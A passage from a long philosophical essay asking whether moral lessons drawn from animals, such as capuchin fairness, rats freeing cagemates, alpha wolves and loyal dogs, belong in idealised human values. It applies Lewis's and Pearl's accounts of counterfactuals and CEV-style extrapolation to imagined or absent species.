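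They left out the dog studies, which usually count how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up. McGetrick and Range (2018), in *Inequity aversion in dogs*, reviewed experiments with more than 140 dogs. Dogs didn't mind getting worse food than their partner, but they did react to getting nothing while a partner got something. Griffiths describes a case of the second kind. *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs' responses in inequity paradigms* reports a later attempt with the paw task that failed to replicate the effect. To count as averse to inequity, the dogs had to give up sooner beside a rewarded dog than when neither dog got food, and sooner than when the food went to an empty space, but they didn't meet both conditions.

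Research on apes has not settled the question. In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) had either a person or a machine hand out the food. The chimpanzees refused more often when a person did it, whether or not a partner was there, which suggests that they were disappointed in the person. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with six bonobos in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, but the bonobos refused most when a machine gave a partner the better food. They didn't refuse more when a person did the same, and the researchers have no good explanation for this. In *Chimpanzees' responses to disadvantageous inequity in a group context*, Martínez and colleagues (2026) let 27 chimpanzees trade while the rest of their group was present. The chimpanzees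 reacted badly to getting less than others when their own food was poor, and more strongly when close companions were around.

Chimpanzees also seem to care about how a person treats them. Scimex's *Chimpanzees can be forgiving when wronged if they know it was unintentional* describes an experiment in which a person gave a chimpanzee the worse of two foods. The chimpanzee was less likely to get upset if it could see that the person couldn't reach the better one, but it made no difference whether the person seemed to know where the better food was. This may be a more promising place than the grapes to look for something like a moral expectation.

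Even a clear finding of inequity aversion wouldn't show that capuchins care about fairness in general. The monkey with the cucumber objects to its own bad deal. A person who cares about fairness also objects when they get the better deal, or when one stranger is treated worse than another. There is better evidence that capuchins return favours. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, which reviews both kinds of result, notes that repeated experiments have consistently found capuchins sharing food with those who shared with them.

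### Rats that free their cagemates

People also cite rats as examples of compassion. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a free rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a small restraining tube. After several sessions, the free rat learned to open the door quickly. It didn't open tubes that were empty or held an object. When the rats had two tubes to open, one holding the cagemate and the other chocolate, they opened both and usually shared the chocolate. According to National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, all the females and about three-quarters of the males opened the door for a trapped rat.

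A free rat might open the door because it wants company. To rule this out, the researchers ran further sessions in which the cagemate came out into a separate compartment, and the free rats kept opening the door. But these rats had already learned that opening the door brought them a companion, so they may have continued out of habit. Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014) tested this in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain “rescue” behavior in rats* and reported that free rats didn't learn to open the door if the cagemate came out into a separate chamber from the start.

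Defenders of the empathy explanation replied with a drug experiment. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats on an anti-anxiety drug still opened a tube to get chocolate but didn't free a trapped cagemate. A rat that only wanted company should have done both. This is decent evidence that distress plays a part, but it doesn't show whether the free rat cares about its cagemate or just wants to stop feeling alarmed.

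The same paper cites an experiment in which rats let a cagemate out of a pool of water but left the door shut when the pool was dry. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues also found that rats preferred to release a wet rat over a dry one. After five more experiments, they attributed the preference to social contact and the attraction of being near the pool.

Other results are mixed. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, found that trained rats opened the door more often, and faster, for a cagemate than for an empty tube. But in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had freed a series of cagemates went on opening the box when it was empty. It is also uncertain whether being trapped distresses the animal. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy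 tests*, shut hamsters in a tube for 15 minutes at a time and found that they still stayed near it and went back in, though rats may respond differently. *Animal empathy reconsidered*, a 2026 review, still treats the trapped-rat case as unresolved.

Rats often free each other, but nobody has established why. A person who admires a rat for putting a friend before chocolate is assuming one of several possible motives.

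### The alpha wolf

People drew a very different lesson from wolves, and the factual account behind it later changed. In 1947, Rudolf Schenkel published a study of captive wolves, largely those in a small enclosure at Basel Zoo. The wolves fought over rank, and Schenkel described a top-ranking male and female that held their position against rivals. Later writers called such animals "alpha" wolves. The idea spread to dog training, where owners were told they had to dominate their dogs, and to popular advice about how men should lead.

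The wolf biologist David Mech helped spread the term "alpha" through a 1970 book. He corrected this usage in 1999 in *Alpha status, dominance, and division of labor in wolf packs*, after watching wild wolves on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic over 13 summers. A typical wild pack is a family, with two parents and their offspring from the last few years. The young wolves usually leave to find mates and start their own packs rather than fight their way to the top of the one they were born in. Mech saw no contests for leadership on the island. He thought that calling the parents "alphas" made no more sense than using the word for a human mother or father, though he allowed that it might suit large packs with several breeding females.

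Schenkel was right about the wolves he saw. Unrelated adults that can't leave may well fight over rank. The error was to treat their behaviour as the natural order among wolves, and then as advice for people.

People can draw a new lesson from the corrected account. Griffiths writes that wolves look after the young, share food with the sick and injured, and cooperate with others who aren't kin, and that early humans copied them. Some of this fits Mech's picture better than the alpha story does. But wild wolves also kill wolves from neighbouring packs, and she doesn't recommend that. Like the admirers of the alpha, she already has some idea of which wolf behaviour is worth copying, so the fact that wolves do something isn't her only reason for recommending it. She could still have learned from wolves, because people also choose which of a human teacher's habits to adopt.

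### Correcting the facts about the animal

A lesson from an animal usually comes with a belief about the animal. The lesson can be tested by replacing that belief with the best available account of the animal and seeing whether the person would still hold the value they took from the lesson. This extends Brandt's procedure to information about the animal.

A manager who humiliates his staff on the grounds that wolf packs need an alpha has not gained a moral insight from wolves. Suppose he learns of David Mech's finding that wild packs are usually families led by the parents. If he then stops believing that leaders should humiliate people, that value depended on a mistake and has no place among his idealised values. If he still believes it, his belief did not depend on the claim about wolves, and he needs some other defence of it.

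The test gives a different result for fairness. Suppose a woman watches the famous video of the capuchin throwing its cucumber and decides to stop putting up with lower pay than her colleagues. Then she reads Ritov and colleagues. She will probably still think she deserves equal pay, because her reasons have to do with her work. But if she had also concluded that a sense of fairness is older than humanity, that belief now looks doubtful. The test can remove a claim about where a value came from without removing the value. The capuchin may have given her the courage to complain, which is useful but isn't evidence that she was right.

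The value can be hard to separate from the belief. Griffiths reports that, among the Chisasibi Cree of northern Canada, hunters must treat caribou well and never take too many. Elders remembered that hunters with repeating rifles had once killed more caribou than they could carry, and that the caribou then disappeared for decades. The herds returned in large numbers in the winter of 1983–84, and the hunters again shot wildly. The next year almost no caribou came. The Elders told the young hunters that they were losing the animals' respect, and a wildlife biologist thought this did more good than any regulation.

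Suppose people learned that the caribou had changed their route for reasons unrelated to the hunt. Restraint would still make sense, since killing animals and leaving them is wasteful and heavy hunting can empty an area. For an outsider, this may be the whole lesson. But some hunters may hold back because they have a relationship with the caribou, who can take offence. For them, learning that the hunt wasn't the cause changes the value itself, and an outsider who says the value "survived" has replaced it with a more familiar one. The caribou also contributed more than the capuchin did, because their absence made people face what the hunt might have done.

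The dog owner can run the same test. Perhaps his dog waited at the door out of habit, or because he fed it every evening. In that case he did have something to offer it, and the dog is a weaker example of loyalty than he thought. Whatever the dog's motives, he may still have learned how much it meant, after his friends had left, to have somebody there when he got home. He can now see what he would be giving to a friend in the same position.

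Bobby passes in the same way. He might have greeted the guards just as happily if they had let him. This would make him a poor judge of character, but his greeting would still have shown the prisoners how easily anyone could have treated them as men.

Whether a value survives a change in the facts can be misleading, so one also has to ask whether the old facts were ever a reason to hold it. A value can survive because the person is too attached to it to reconsider, as with the childhood desires that no information can remove. A value can also be lost for a bad reason. An owner who discovers that his dog was only hungry might become bitter and decide that loyalty is a sham, but the dog's appetite has no bearing on whether he should abandon his friends.

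If the value survives and nobody can say what the animal contributed, the lesson was probably a human value that people read into the animal. It might still be correct. If so, it belongs in an idealised account on the same terms as any other human value, and it doesn't depend on the animal.

### What decoding animal communication could add

The test depends on good information about animals, and researchers are trying to get more of it by studying the sounds animals make. In one of the most careful studies, published in 2025, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend recorded about 700 calls and call combinations from wild bonobos. Each time, they noted about 300 details of the context, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next, and they inferred each call's meaning from the situations in which bonobos used it. They found that bonobos combine calls in ways that depend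 on the meanings of the parts, and that in some combinations one call seems to modify the other.

Machine learning lets researchers search much larger collections of recordings. In 2025 Google announced DolphinGemma, a model that learns from recordings of wild dolphins to predict which sound is likely to come next. Project CETI, which studies sperm whales, has found that their patterns of clicks vary more systematically than researchers had realised. The Earth Species Project is building tools that work across many species.

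Work like this could help settle some of the disputes above. If capuchins made one kind of call when a grape went to a partner and another when it went to an empty compartment, that would be new evidence about what bothers them. Better readings of distress could show whether a rat minds being in the tube. New facts could also directly change what people care about, as Veronika's broom might change the farmer's mind about his cows.

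None of this research has yet produced a moral lesson or shown that an animal makes moral judgments. Researchers can know when a bonobo calls without knowing what it thinks, and a model can predict a dolphin's next whistle without anyone understanding what the whistles mean. Methods that rely on sounds and movements can also detect only what animals express. A zoo elephant might rumble and pace in the same way whether it wants to leave its enclosure or misses its family.

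The technology could also reproduce human assumptions about animals. One company already sells a collar that it claims can recognise a dog's emotions. If owners label the examples used to train such a system, it will learn what owners believe. Alexandra Horowitz tested one such belief in 2009 by misleading owners about whether their dogs had eaten a forbidden treat. The dogs' "guilty look" depended on whether the owner scolded them, not on whether they had eaten the treat. A collar trained on owners' opinions might report guilt every time someone scolded a dog, and the owner would take this as confirmation that the dog felt guilty.

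Even with an accurate translation, the listener would still have to decide the moral question. Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. If a translation showed that a chimpanzee approved of these killings, people would learn something about chimpanzees but wouldn't gain a reason to attack their own neighbours.

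## Stating the counterfactual when a species is absent

Suppose the dog owner has checked his facts and still thinks his dog showed him how much it matters when somebody stays. He can ask whether people at their best would hold this value if dogs had never existed. Two people could agree about everything his dog did and taught him and still give opposite answers, because they imagine different worlds without dogs.

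### The closest world without dogs

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 published versions of what is probably still the most popular account of counterfactuals among philosophers. To decide whether a glass would have broken if you had dropped it, you consider worlds that are as much like ours as possible except that you dropped the glass, so you ignore worlds where bubble wrap suddenly appears around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the general rule that "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. Lewis took "closest" to mean "most similar to the actual world".

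The sentence "if there had been no dogs, people would not have valued loyalty to a friend with nothing to offer" is true if people lack that value in all the closest worlds without dogs. Lewis allowed worlds to tie for closest, so people might have the value in some of these worlds and lack it in others. In that case, it is true neither that they would have valued such loyalty nor that they wouldn't have, and we can only say that they might have.

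Overall similarity to our world does not settle what would have happened without dogs. Someone might argue that people would have learned loyalty anyway, because a dogless world where they learned it from horses is more like ours than one where they never learned it. Kit Fine's 1975 objection to Lewis shows what is wrong with this argument. Suppose Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and he never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. If overall similarity decided the matter, we would have to say that pressing the button would not have led to war.

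Lewis replied in 1979 with a list of priorities for judging closeness, starting with the most important:

1. Avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature ("big miracles").
2. Match our history exactly over as much of space and time as possible.
3. Avoid small, local violations as well ("little miracles").
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about a great deal.

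The last item rules out the argument about horses. A world without dogs isn't closer to ours just because its people end up with our values. The claim that they would learn loyalty from horses has to follow from what people and horses are like.

Lewis's list doesn't fit every case. Suppose you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. People will tell you that you would have won if you had bet. They are keeping the result of the toss, even though it came after your decision. Lewis admitted he didn't know what to make of this. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* offers further counterexamples and argues for different weights. People often think about the dog owner in the same way. They take away the dog but keep the lost job and friends, although in a world without dogs he might have had a different career. This is reasonable if they want to know what the dog added to a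 life like his, but they learn little from it about what people in a dogless world would be like.

The purpose of the question can also change the answer. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined Caesar in charge during the Korean War. It sounds right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if we are discussing his brutality, but it sounds better to say that he would have used catapults if we are discussing his choice of weapons. Similarly, a historian who asks about a world without dogs will probably keep early humans as they were and let everything afterwards change, while a moral philosopher is more likely to keep the owner and his troubles.

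### The date of the change

Suppose the wolves that became dogs had kept away from human camps more than ten thousand years ago. People would have hunted, herded and guarded their homes differently. They would have met different partners and had different children, and after enough generations none of the people alive today would exist. Without the owner or his grandmother, the question becomes whether strangers with much the same biology as ours but a different history would care about loyalty. The answer depends on thousands of years of events that nobody can reconstruct.

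Suppose instead that every dog vanished yesterday. The owner has already learned his lesson, and he might learn it again when he comes home to an empty house. Everyone else still has the stories about faithful dogs, so even a child born tomorrow could learn the lesson from them. The value survives, but only because dogs existed long enough for people to learn it from them.

If dogs had died out in 1900, children today would know them from novels and proverbs. Some would learn the owner's lesson from these, and others would find the stories sentimental because they had never seen an animal behave like that.

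The wording of the question partly determines when the imagined world departs from ours. Lewis's first priority is to avoid large miracles, such as hundreds of millions of dogs vanishing yesterday against the laws of nature. His second is to match our history for as long as possible, which favours a late change. So the closest world for "if there were no dogs today" is probably one where a virus mutated some years ago and killed them all. Most of the people in it also exist in our world, and they remember dogs. "If there had never been any dogs" requires a change before domestication, though perhaps only in the behaviour of a few wolves.

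The opening question was about dogs never having existed, so on Lewis's priorities it concerns the strangers, though most people who ask it probably don't have them in mind. An owner who says "without my dog I would never have understood this" is usually thinking of his own life without a dog, in a world that still has plenty of them.

Some philosophers evaluate "if A were true, C would be true" by chance instead of similarity, asking how likely C was, given A, shortly before events ruled A out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this test is hard to apply to a sentence like "if cats were able to talk", because it's unclear when events ruled out talking cats. It is also unclear when they ruled out a world without dogs. The chance that people would come to value loyalty without dogs may have been quite different at the start of domestication and a thousand years later.

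Choosing a date isn't enough to settle the counterfactual, because further details can reverse the answer. If there had been no dogs, the owner might never have learned his lesson. If there had been no dogs and he had nursed his dying father, he would have learned it. If there had been no dogs and he had nursed a father who cursed him every day, perhaps he wouldn't have. All three statements can be true, because each added detail changes which possible worlds are the closest ones to consider.

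The linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of counterfactuals suggests a practical way to handle this. On her view, the context of a counterfactual supplies some facts that are not negotiable and others that we keep as far as the "if" clause allows. Someone asking about dogs could list both kinds of fact. They might treat human biology as not negotiable, and keep the rest of human history wherever the absence of dogs permits. Another person could then dispute the lists instead of arguing about "what would have happened".

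### Cutting one link in the chain

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed a method that doesn't require a story about how the dogs came to be missing. You list the relevant variables and write an equation for each one that depends on others. To test a counterfactual, you replace the equation for the variable you want to change with a fixed value, which Pearl calls an *intervention*. You then recalculate everything that depends on that variable and leave everything earlier in the chain unchanged.

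In the dog owner's case, the chain runs from the species to his encounters with it, from those encounters to the lesson, and from the lesson to a value that he endorses on reflection. He could also learn the lesson in other ways. A simple model might look like this:

```
he lives with a dog   = dogs exist AND he adopts one
he knows dog stories  = dogs exist AND people tell stories about them
he learns the lesson  = he lives with a dog OR he knows dog stories
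                        OR a person sets the example OR another animal does
he endorses the value = he learns the lesson AND it survives reflection
```

Suppose nobody in his life set the example, and he has known no animals besides his dog. If we set "he adopts a dog" to false, he no longer lives with a dog, but he can still learn the lesson from a story about a dog that waited years for its dead master. If we set "dogs exist" to false, there is no such story either, and he never learns the lesson. Suppose instead that his grandmother had stood by a friend whom everyone else abandoned. He then learns the lesson from her in both cases.

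As the model shows, fiction doesn't automatically count as a rival route. A story about a faithful dog would give the owner another way to learn if he had never had a dog, but not if dogs had never existed. A novel about two human friends might not depend on dogs, but even his grandmother's example might depend on them if she had learned from a dog herself.

The absence of dogs might itself open other routes to the lesson, since people might have tamed some other animal and become just as attached to it. If we add this to the model, setting "dogs exist" to false can leave the lesson in place. The owner's dog still taught him the lesson, even if some other animal would have done so in its absence. Philosophers once hoped to say that one event causes another just when the second wouldn't have happened without the first, but they now generally agree that this is too simple.

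"OR" is a crude way to combine influences, because a story might move only someone who has already had a pet. The equations also rely on counterfactual claims, since writing that a person's example is enough assumes that it would have been enough without dogs. We can only estimate the equations in a world where nearly everyone has met a dog. The model is useful mainly because people have to say which routes they think are independent, so others can check.

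### Whose values to idealise

So far we have considered what people would value if their surroundings or history had been different. Most idealising theories instead start from people as they are. Sobel describes the full-information account as taking an actual person and improving only her information about the world and about what the options in her life would be like. In Pearl's terms, we set her knowledge directly and leave her other characteristics alone. CEV also starts from the people who now exist.

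We can therefore keep actual people and vary only what their idealised selves experience. The question about dogs becomes whether our idealised selves would still value loyalty if they learned nothing from dogs. The owner still exists, and we don't have to guess at thousands of years of alternative history. But we have to decide what to withhold from him. It's easy to take away his own dog, but if we take away everything dogs have contributed to his mind, we also lose stories, figures of speech and perhaps some of what his grandmother taught him. If we take away enough, it's doubtful that the person who remains is still him.

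We can also ask whether loyalty would be valuable in a dogless world by the standards of our actual idealised values, which we work out without withholding anything about dogs. The answers to these questions can differ. People in a dogless world might never value loyalty, while our idealised selves might come to value it without any help from dogs. Or our idealised selves might need dogs to come to value it, and then judge that people in the dogless world are missing something.

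Keeping actual people matters even more for the animal that mourns strangers. If we rewrite history to include it, we have to ask what people would value after their ancestors had lived beside it for thousands of years. Those people would not be us, and it isn't clear why their values belong in an account of ours. If we keep actual people, we ask what we would value after getting to know the animal, so we don't have to rewrite evolutionary history or choose a date.

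Some accounts would not give our idealised selves this experience. Sobel's description covers options that might be part of a person's life, and living with an animal that doesn't exist is not one of them. He notes that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and someone who has never thought about the animal has no false beliefs about it. Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination, which might include the ability to imagine living with such an animal.

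Idealised people might not need the animal, though. Anyone has the option of mourning a stranger or staying with a ruined friend. Sobel quotes Henry Sidgwick's demand for a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what one desires. A perfect forecast of staying with a friend would presumably include what it means to the friend, which seems to be most of what the owner learned from his dog. If so, people in a world without dogs would learn it from the forecast.

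The counterfactual works only if the dog gave the owner a better idea of what staying is like. If the dog instead changed what he was able to care about, a person without a dog could predict the same experience and still not be moved by it.

### A species that never existed

The question of what we would have learned from an animal that never existed has no answer until someone specifies the animal, the people learning from it and their contact with it. People sometimes ask the question as though the answer were merely hard to discover.

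The description "a social animal that mourns strangers" fits many possible animals. One might be a relative of the elephant that stands for hours beside any dead member of its species. Another might be a bird that flocks around corpses and wails because the noise drives off scavengers. People who lived near the first might come to think that nobody should die unmourned, while people who lived near the second might decide that mourning is a reflex and take their own grief less seriously.

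People could learn different things from the same animal depending on how they met it. Farmers who raised it for meat would hear it mourn the animals they had killed, and might either give up farming or learn to ignore the mourning. Visitors to a zoo might never see it meet a stranger. If the animals came to human funerals, one village might find this comforting while another believed they brought death and hunted them.

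What people would learn also depends on their values and past experience. People who already mourn strangers would have little to learn, and people who think grief should be private might dislike the animal. Sobel notes that nobody could experience all of their possible first kisses, because after one kiss the next is no longer a first. Similarly, someone who has lived with dogs can't meet the new animal as their first animal companion. They might see it as an odd kind of dog and learn little that they didn't already know.

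Even a long description may leave several outcomes open. If nobody ever flips a certain fair coin, the natural answer to whether it would have landed heads is that it had a 50% chance. Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, because physics leaves a tiny chance that almost anything would have turned out differently. Others reply that these counterfactuals are unsettled, or that they are true as long as we ignore such remote possibilities. With an invented animal the alternatives aren't remote, so on any of these views we shouldn't say flatly that it "would have taught us" to mourn strangers. It would be better to give a rough probability for each lesson, and to admit when the outcomes vary too widely for that.

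A description can also include too much. If someone defines the animal as one whose company would convince us that every stranger deserves to be mourned, then by definition it would teach us this. But we learn nothing about ourselves from this, because anyone could define another animal whose company would convince us of the opposite. A useful description covers what the animal does, senses and needs, and leaves open how it would affect people.

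A philosopher in a world without dogs would have the same trouble with dogs. She might imagine "a tame wolf that waits at the door" and wonder what it would teach anyone. We can fill in the details because we know how dogs live with people and what some owners say they have learned from them.

### When the imagined experience creates the want

Even when we have specified the animal, the contact and the learner, we can still go wrong by asking what the learner wants after the contact. Take a theory on which living near an animal is good for a person exactly when she would want it if she knew from experience what it was like. Ruth is content with her life and has never met the animal that mourns strangers. To apply the theory, we imagine her living beside a group of them for ten years. She comes to know each of them, and when we bring her home she misses them terribly and wants to go back.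 The theory implies that living near them would be good for the actual Ruth. But the actual Ruth doesn't miss anyone, and the ten imagined years created the longing that we are treating as evidence about her.

This is the conditional fallacy, in which the "if" clause of a definition changes the thing being defined. Shope wrote in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978) that many philosophers had committed it and that nobody had yet clearly described it. Most of his examples came from the theory of knowledge, but he also found the fallacy in ethics, including John Rawls's definition of "good".

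The fallacy can also hide a need. Suppose the animal is slow and teaches patience to anyone who lives with it. After ten years with it, Ruth would have so much patience that she wouldn't want more, but the actual Ruth badly needs some.

The usual fix is to ask an ideal advisor what she wants for the actual person. Ruth-Plus has had the ten years but knows that Ruth hasn't, so she has no reason to relieve a longing that Ruth doesn't feel. She can also see that Ruth needs patience. This works well for needs and longings.

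It works less well for moral lessons. Suppose the ten years also convinced Ruth-Plus that nobody should die unmourned. She will want Ruth to live by this conviction because she thinks it's right. Separating Ruth's needs from Ruth-Plus's doesn't help, since the conviction isn't a need. The conviction may be an insight, or it may come from ten lonely years among grieving animals, and Ruth-Plus could be equally sincere either way.

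An advisor may also become too different from the person she advises. A reader commenting on Arbital's page about CEV mentions Sobel's objection that an ideal advisor might recommend death because the person's ordinary life would seem hopeless compared with the advisor's own. The commenter suggests limiting the advisor to knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources. This would keep Ruth-Plus closer to Ruth. But no amount of time would let Ruth live with an animal that doesn't exist, so the limit seems to rule out the ten years. It would also rule out living with dogs if the person's world had none.

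Philosophers have met a similar problem with dispositions such as fragility. C. B. Martin showed that a simple analysis of dispositions can fail. The analysis holds that something is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way on meeting the stimulus. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, gives the example of a disc that would cause him a sensation of yellow if he and it came together. The analysis fails for a dead wire with a device that switches on the current whenever something touches it. The wire isn't live, but it would give you a shock if you touched it.

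*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* explains that Lewis accepted Martin's objection and repaired the analysis. In his version, a thing has a disposition if some intrinsic property it has now would, together with the stimulus, cause the response if the thing met the stimulus and kept that property for long enough. The dead wire fails this test because the response depends on the device changing the wire.

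The repair helps us tell whether dogs reveal a disposition to value loyalty or create one. If an owner's existing capacity for attachment, together with his dog's company, led him to value loyalty, the dog revealed a disposition that people in a dogless world may share. If the dog instead created the disposition by changing him, as the device changes the wire, we can't attribute it to people in that world.

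Lewis's repair is hard to apply strictly to people, because learning changes the learner. If everything in the owner's mind had to stay the same, he couldn't learn from anything. But if he only had to keep his capacity to change, we would have to count values he could acquire through brainwashing. Anyone who uses the repair therefore has to say which features of a person must stay the same, and answering "whatever makes a change count as learning" only restates the problem.

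### Anchoring values to people as they are

Lewis's theory of value is also about what we are disposed to do, so its answer for a dogless world depends on whether "we" means the people who live there or us. The second reading *anchors* value to the dispositions we actually have. If people in the dogless world would never care about a ruined friend, then on the anchored reading they fail to care about something valuable, while on the other reading loyalty isn't a value in their world.

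Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's name for his position, "subjectivism with bells and whistles", and explains that on this view what a person correctly calls good depends, broadly, on that person's attitudes. A subjectivist has reason to like anchoring because it avoids the conclusion that cruelty would have been good if we had been disposed to value it.

For each person at each moment, Arbital explicitly identifies what is right with the result of extrapolating that person's actual mind. Nobody can calculate this result, but it stays the same when we imagine the person with a different brain, so a pill that makes murder seem right doesn't make it right. Arbital compares this to counting. If human history had gone differently, our brains might do something other than count when we look at six apples, but there would still be six apples on the table.

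On this view, removing dogs from history can't make it right to abandon a friend. If extrapolating our actual minds leads to loyalty, then loyalty is right, in our sense of the word, even in a world where nobody ever thought of it. The opening question about dogs is therefore a question about our actual minds, and so is the question about the animal that mourns strangers. It doesn't matter what people would have valued if their ancestors had lived with that animal. The animal's lesson can be right only if extrapolating our actual minds would lead to it.

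This may seem like only a trick with words. People in the dogless world can anchor "right" to their own minds and might conclude that our pets have made us sentimental. Neither side would be mistaken about its own word, and we might easily have been on the other side. Anchoring determines which standard we use when we talk about other worlds, but it doesn't explain why ours deserves more respect than theirs. This will bother anyone who believes that loyalty has worth independent of what people desire. It should bother a subjectivist less, since subjectivists hold that every standard depends on someone's desires.

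The counterfactual also needs a date, because Arbital defines what is right for a person *at a particular moment*, and the owner has changed since he got the dog. Suppose we choose the week before he brought it home. If extrapolating his mind at that time would have led to loyalty, nothing changes, and the dog only led him to it sooner. If not, then by the reasoning about the pill, the dog made him want something that wasn't right by his earlier standard.

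Comparing a dog to a pill suggests a test, though the comparison seems harsh. The owner would have to show that his earlier self, with more knowledge and more time to think, would accept living with a dog as a good way to find out what matters. An account anchored to the present owner skips this test because it starts from a man who already holds the value.

### What to specify for each kind of absence

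People can lack experience of a species for different reasons. An animal in an unexplored ocean trench already exists, so a fully informed advisor would know how it lives, though not what long contact with it would do to people. Sailors met the dodo and left some descriptions and drawings, but no human ever met a dinosaur. For an extinct animal, we also have to choose between imagining that it survived, which changes history, and giving our idealised selves the experience of knowing it as it was.

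The table lists what we need to specify in each situation to make the question clear. Whether the resulting lesson should count is a separate decision. In every row, we also have to say whose values we are idealising and which moment we anchor them to.

| Situation | What we have to go on | What we have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| People have met it (dogs) | Real contact and the lessons people report | Whether we remove it from one life, from the present or from all of history; the date of the change; which other routes to the lesson remain |
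| It exists, but nobody has met it (an animal in an ocean trench) | Facts about the animal that an advisor could know | Who meets it, how and for how long; whether idealised people know only the facts or also what its company is like |
| It is extinct (the dodo, a dinosaur) | Remains, and sometimes reports from people who met it | Whether it survives and until when, or whether idealised people get to know it as it was; what kind of contact they have |
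| It never existed (the animal that mourns strangers) | Only a description | Its behaviour, senses and needs, without building in the lesson; the manner of contact; who the learners are and which animals they already know |

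## Deciding which lessons to admit

Once we have specified a species, the contact and the learners, we can say roughly what people would have come to value. We still have to decide whether that value belongs in an account of our own values. Leaving out something that improved people would have learned seems narrow-minded, but there are so many possible animals that it seems reckless to admit a value just because one of them would have taught it.

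### The case for admitting lessons from absent species

One argument for admitting them starts with the person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it. If a blight had destroyed every pineapple before he was born, his tastes would be the same, and we could still say he was missing something he would have loved. In the same way, people in a world without dogs are missing whatever dogs would have taught them, and we are missing whatever we would have learned from the animal that mourns strangers. Anyone ignorant of these lessons seems less than fully informed.

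The argument works better for lessons than for tastes. The man can't benefit from pineapple once the blight has destroyed it, but we have many opportunities to mourn strangers.

People also judge ideas without asking where they came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves. Aesop's fables suggest that we can judge moral lessons in the same way. In one, a lion lets a mouse go, and the mouse later frees the lion by gnawing through a hunter's ropes. Nobody believes this happened, but a reader may come away less inclined to look down on people who seem to have nothing to offer. So it seems a moral lesson can be good even if the animal that inspired it wasn't real.

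But the fables don't justify admitting the lessons of every possible species. Somebody invented the mouse and other people heard the story, so its lesson reached them through a story that actually existed. The lessons of an animal that nobody has ever imagined can't reach anyone this way. The fables also conflict with one another. In one, a farmer warms a freezing viper against his chest, and it bites him. Readers have to judge for themselves when to be merciful, as the lion was, and when mercy is too dangerous.

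Yudkowsky refuses to extrapolate a person deciding alone in a padded cell. A defender of absent species might argue by analogy that humanity as a whole has been living in a padded cell, with only the companions that evolution happened to supply.

Yudkowsky's main reason for including company is accuracy, which doesn't support adding the animal that mourns strangers. Nobody will predictably meet it, so including it would make the extrapolation less accurate. But people partly made dogs, by choosing which animals to keep and breed. If our descendants will predictably create new companions, those animals are part of our future too, and accuracy is also a reason to include them.

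His other reason, that company helps make people nicer, might apply to an imaginary companion as well as a real one. But the designer would have to choose the imaginary companions. If she chose a gentle animal because it would make people gentle, she would be adding her own view of how people should be. Yudkowsky wants to avoid this because he thinks the programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

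### Possible species would teach opposite things

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if its intellect became nearly as well developed as ours. He reasoned that hunger passes and is hard to recall vividly, while the social instincts persist. An animal that could remember its past would therefore feel dissatisfied after following a passing impulse at the expense of its companions.

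Darwin thought such an animal could acquire a conscience different from ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would aspire to a milder solution. Darwin doubted this, because he believed many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. Frances Power Cobbe objected that human virtue would end if people generally accepted his theory. Darwin answered that he hoped few people's belief in the permanence of virtue was so weak.

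Darwin's people don't learn their duty from an animal, but we can adapt his example into a lesson from an absent species. We can imagine human children who grow up in the hives of creatures that live like bees but are as intelligent as we are. These children come to believe in the *bees' duty*, that sisters ought to kill their brothers when the hive has no more use for them. We can just as easily imagine another species whose company would convince children that they must never harm a brother. If we admit whatever any possible animal would teach, we have to admit both of these contradictory lessons.

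In her 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street uses cases like this to argue that our basic evaluative attitudes would have been very different if we had evolved to live as some other social animals do. This is a problem for moral realists, who think that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes are. If natural selection had nothing to do with these independent values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had led us to them. A realist could reply that recognising the true values helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks a better scientific explanation is that attitudes such as caring about one's children led people to do things that helped the children survive, whether or not the attitudes were true.

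Some realists answer that "good" refers to a natural property, much as "water" refers to H2O. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes Street's response that another community's word could have referred to a different property, and that there is "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" that makes one community's sense of the word better. The children of the hive could call killing their brothers "good" and be using their own word correctly.

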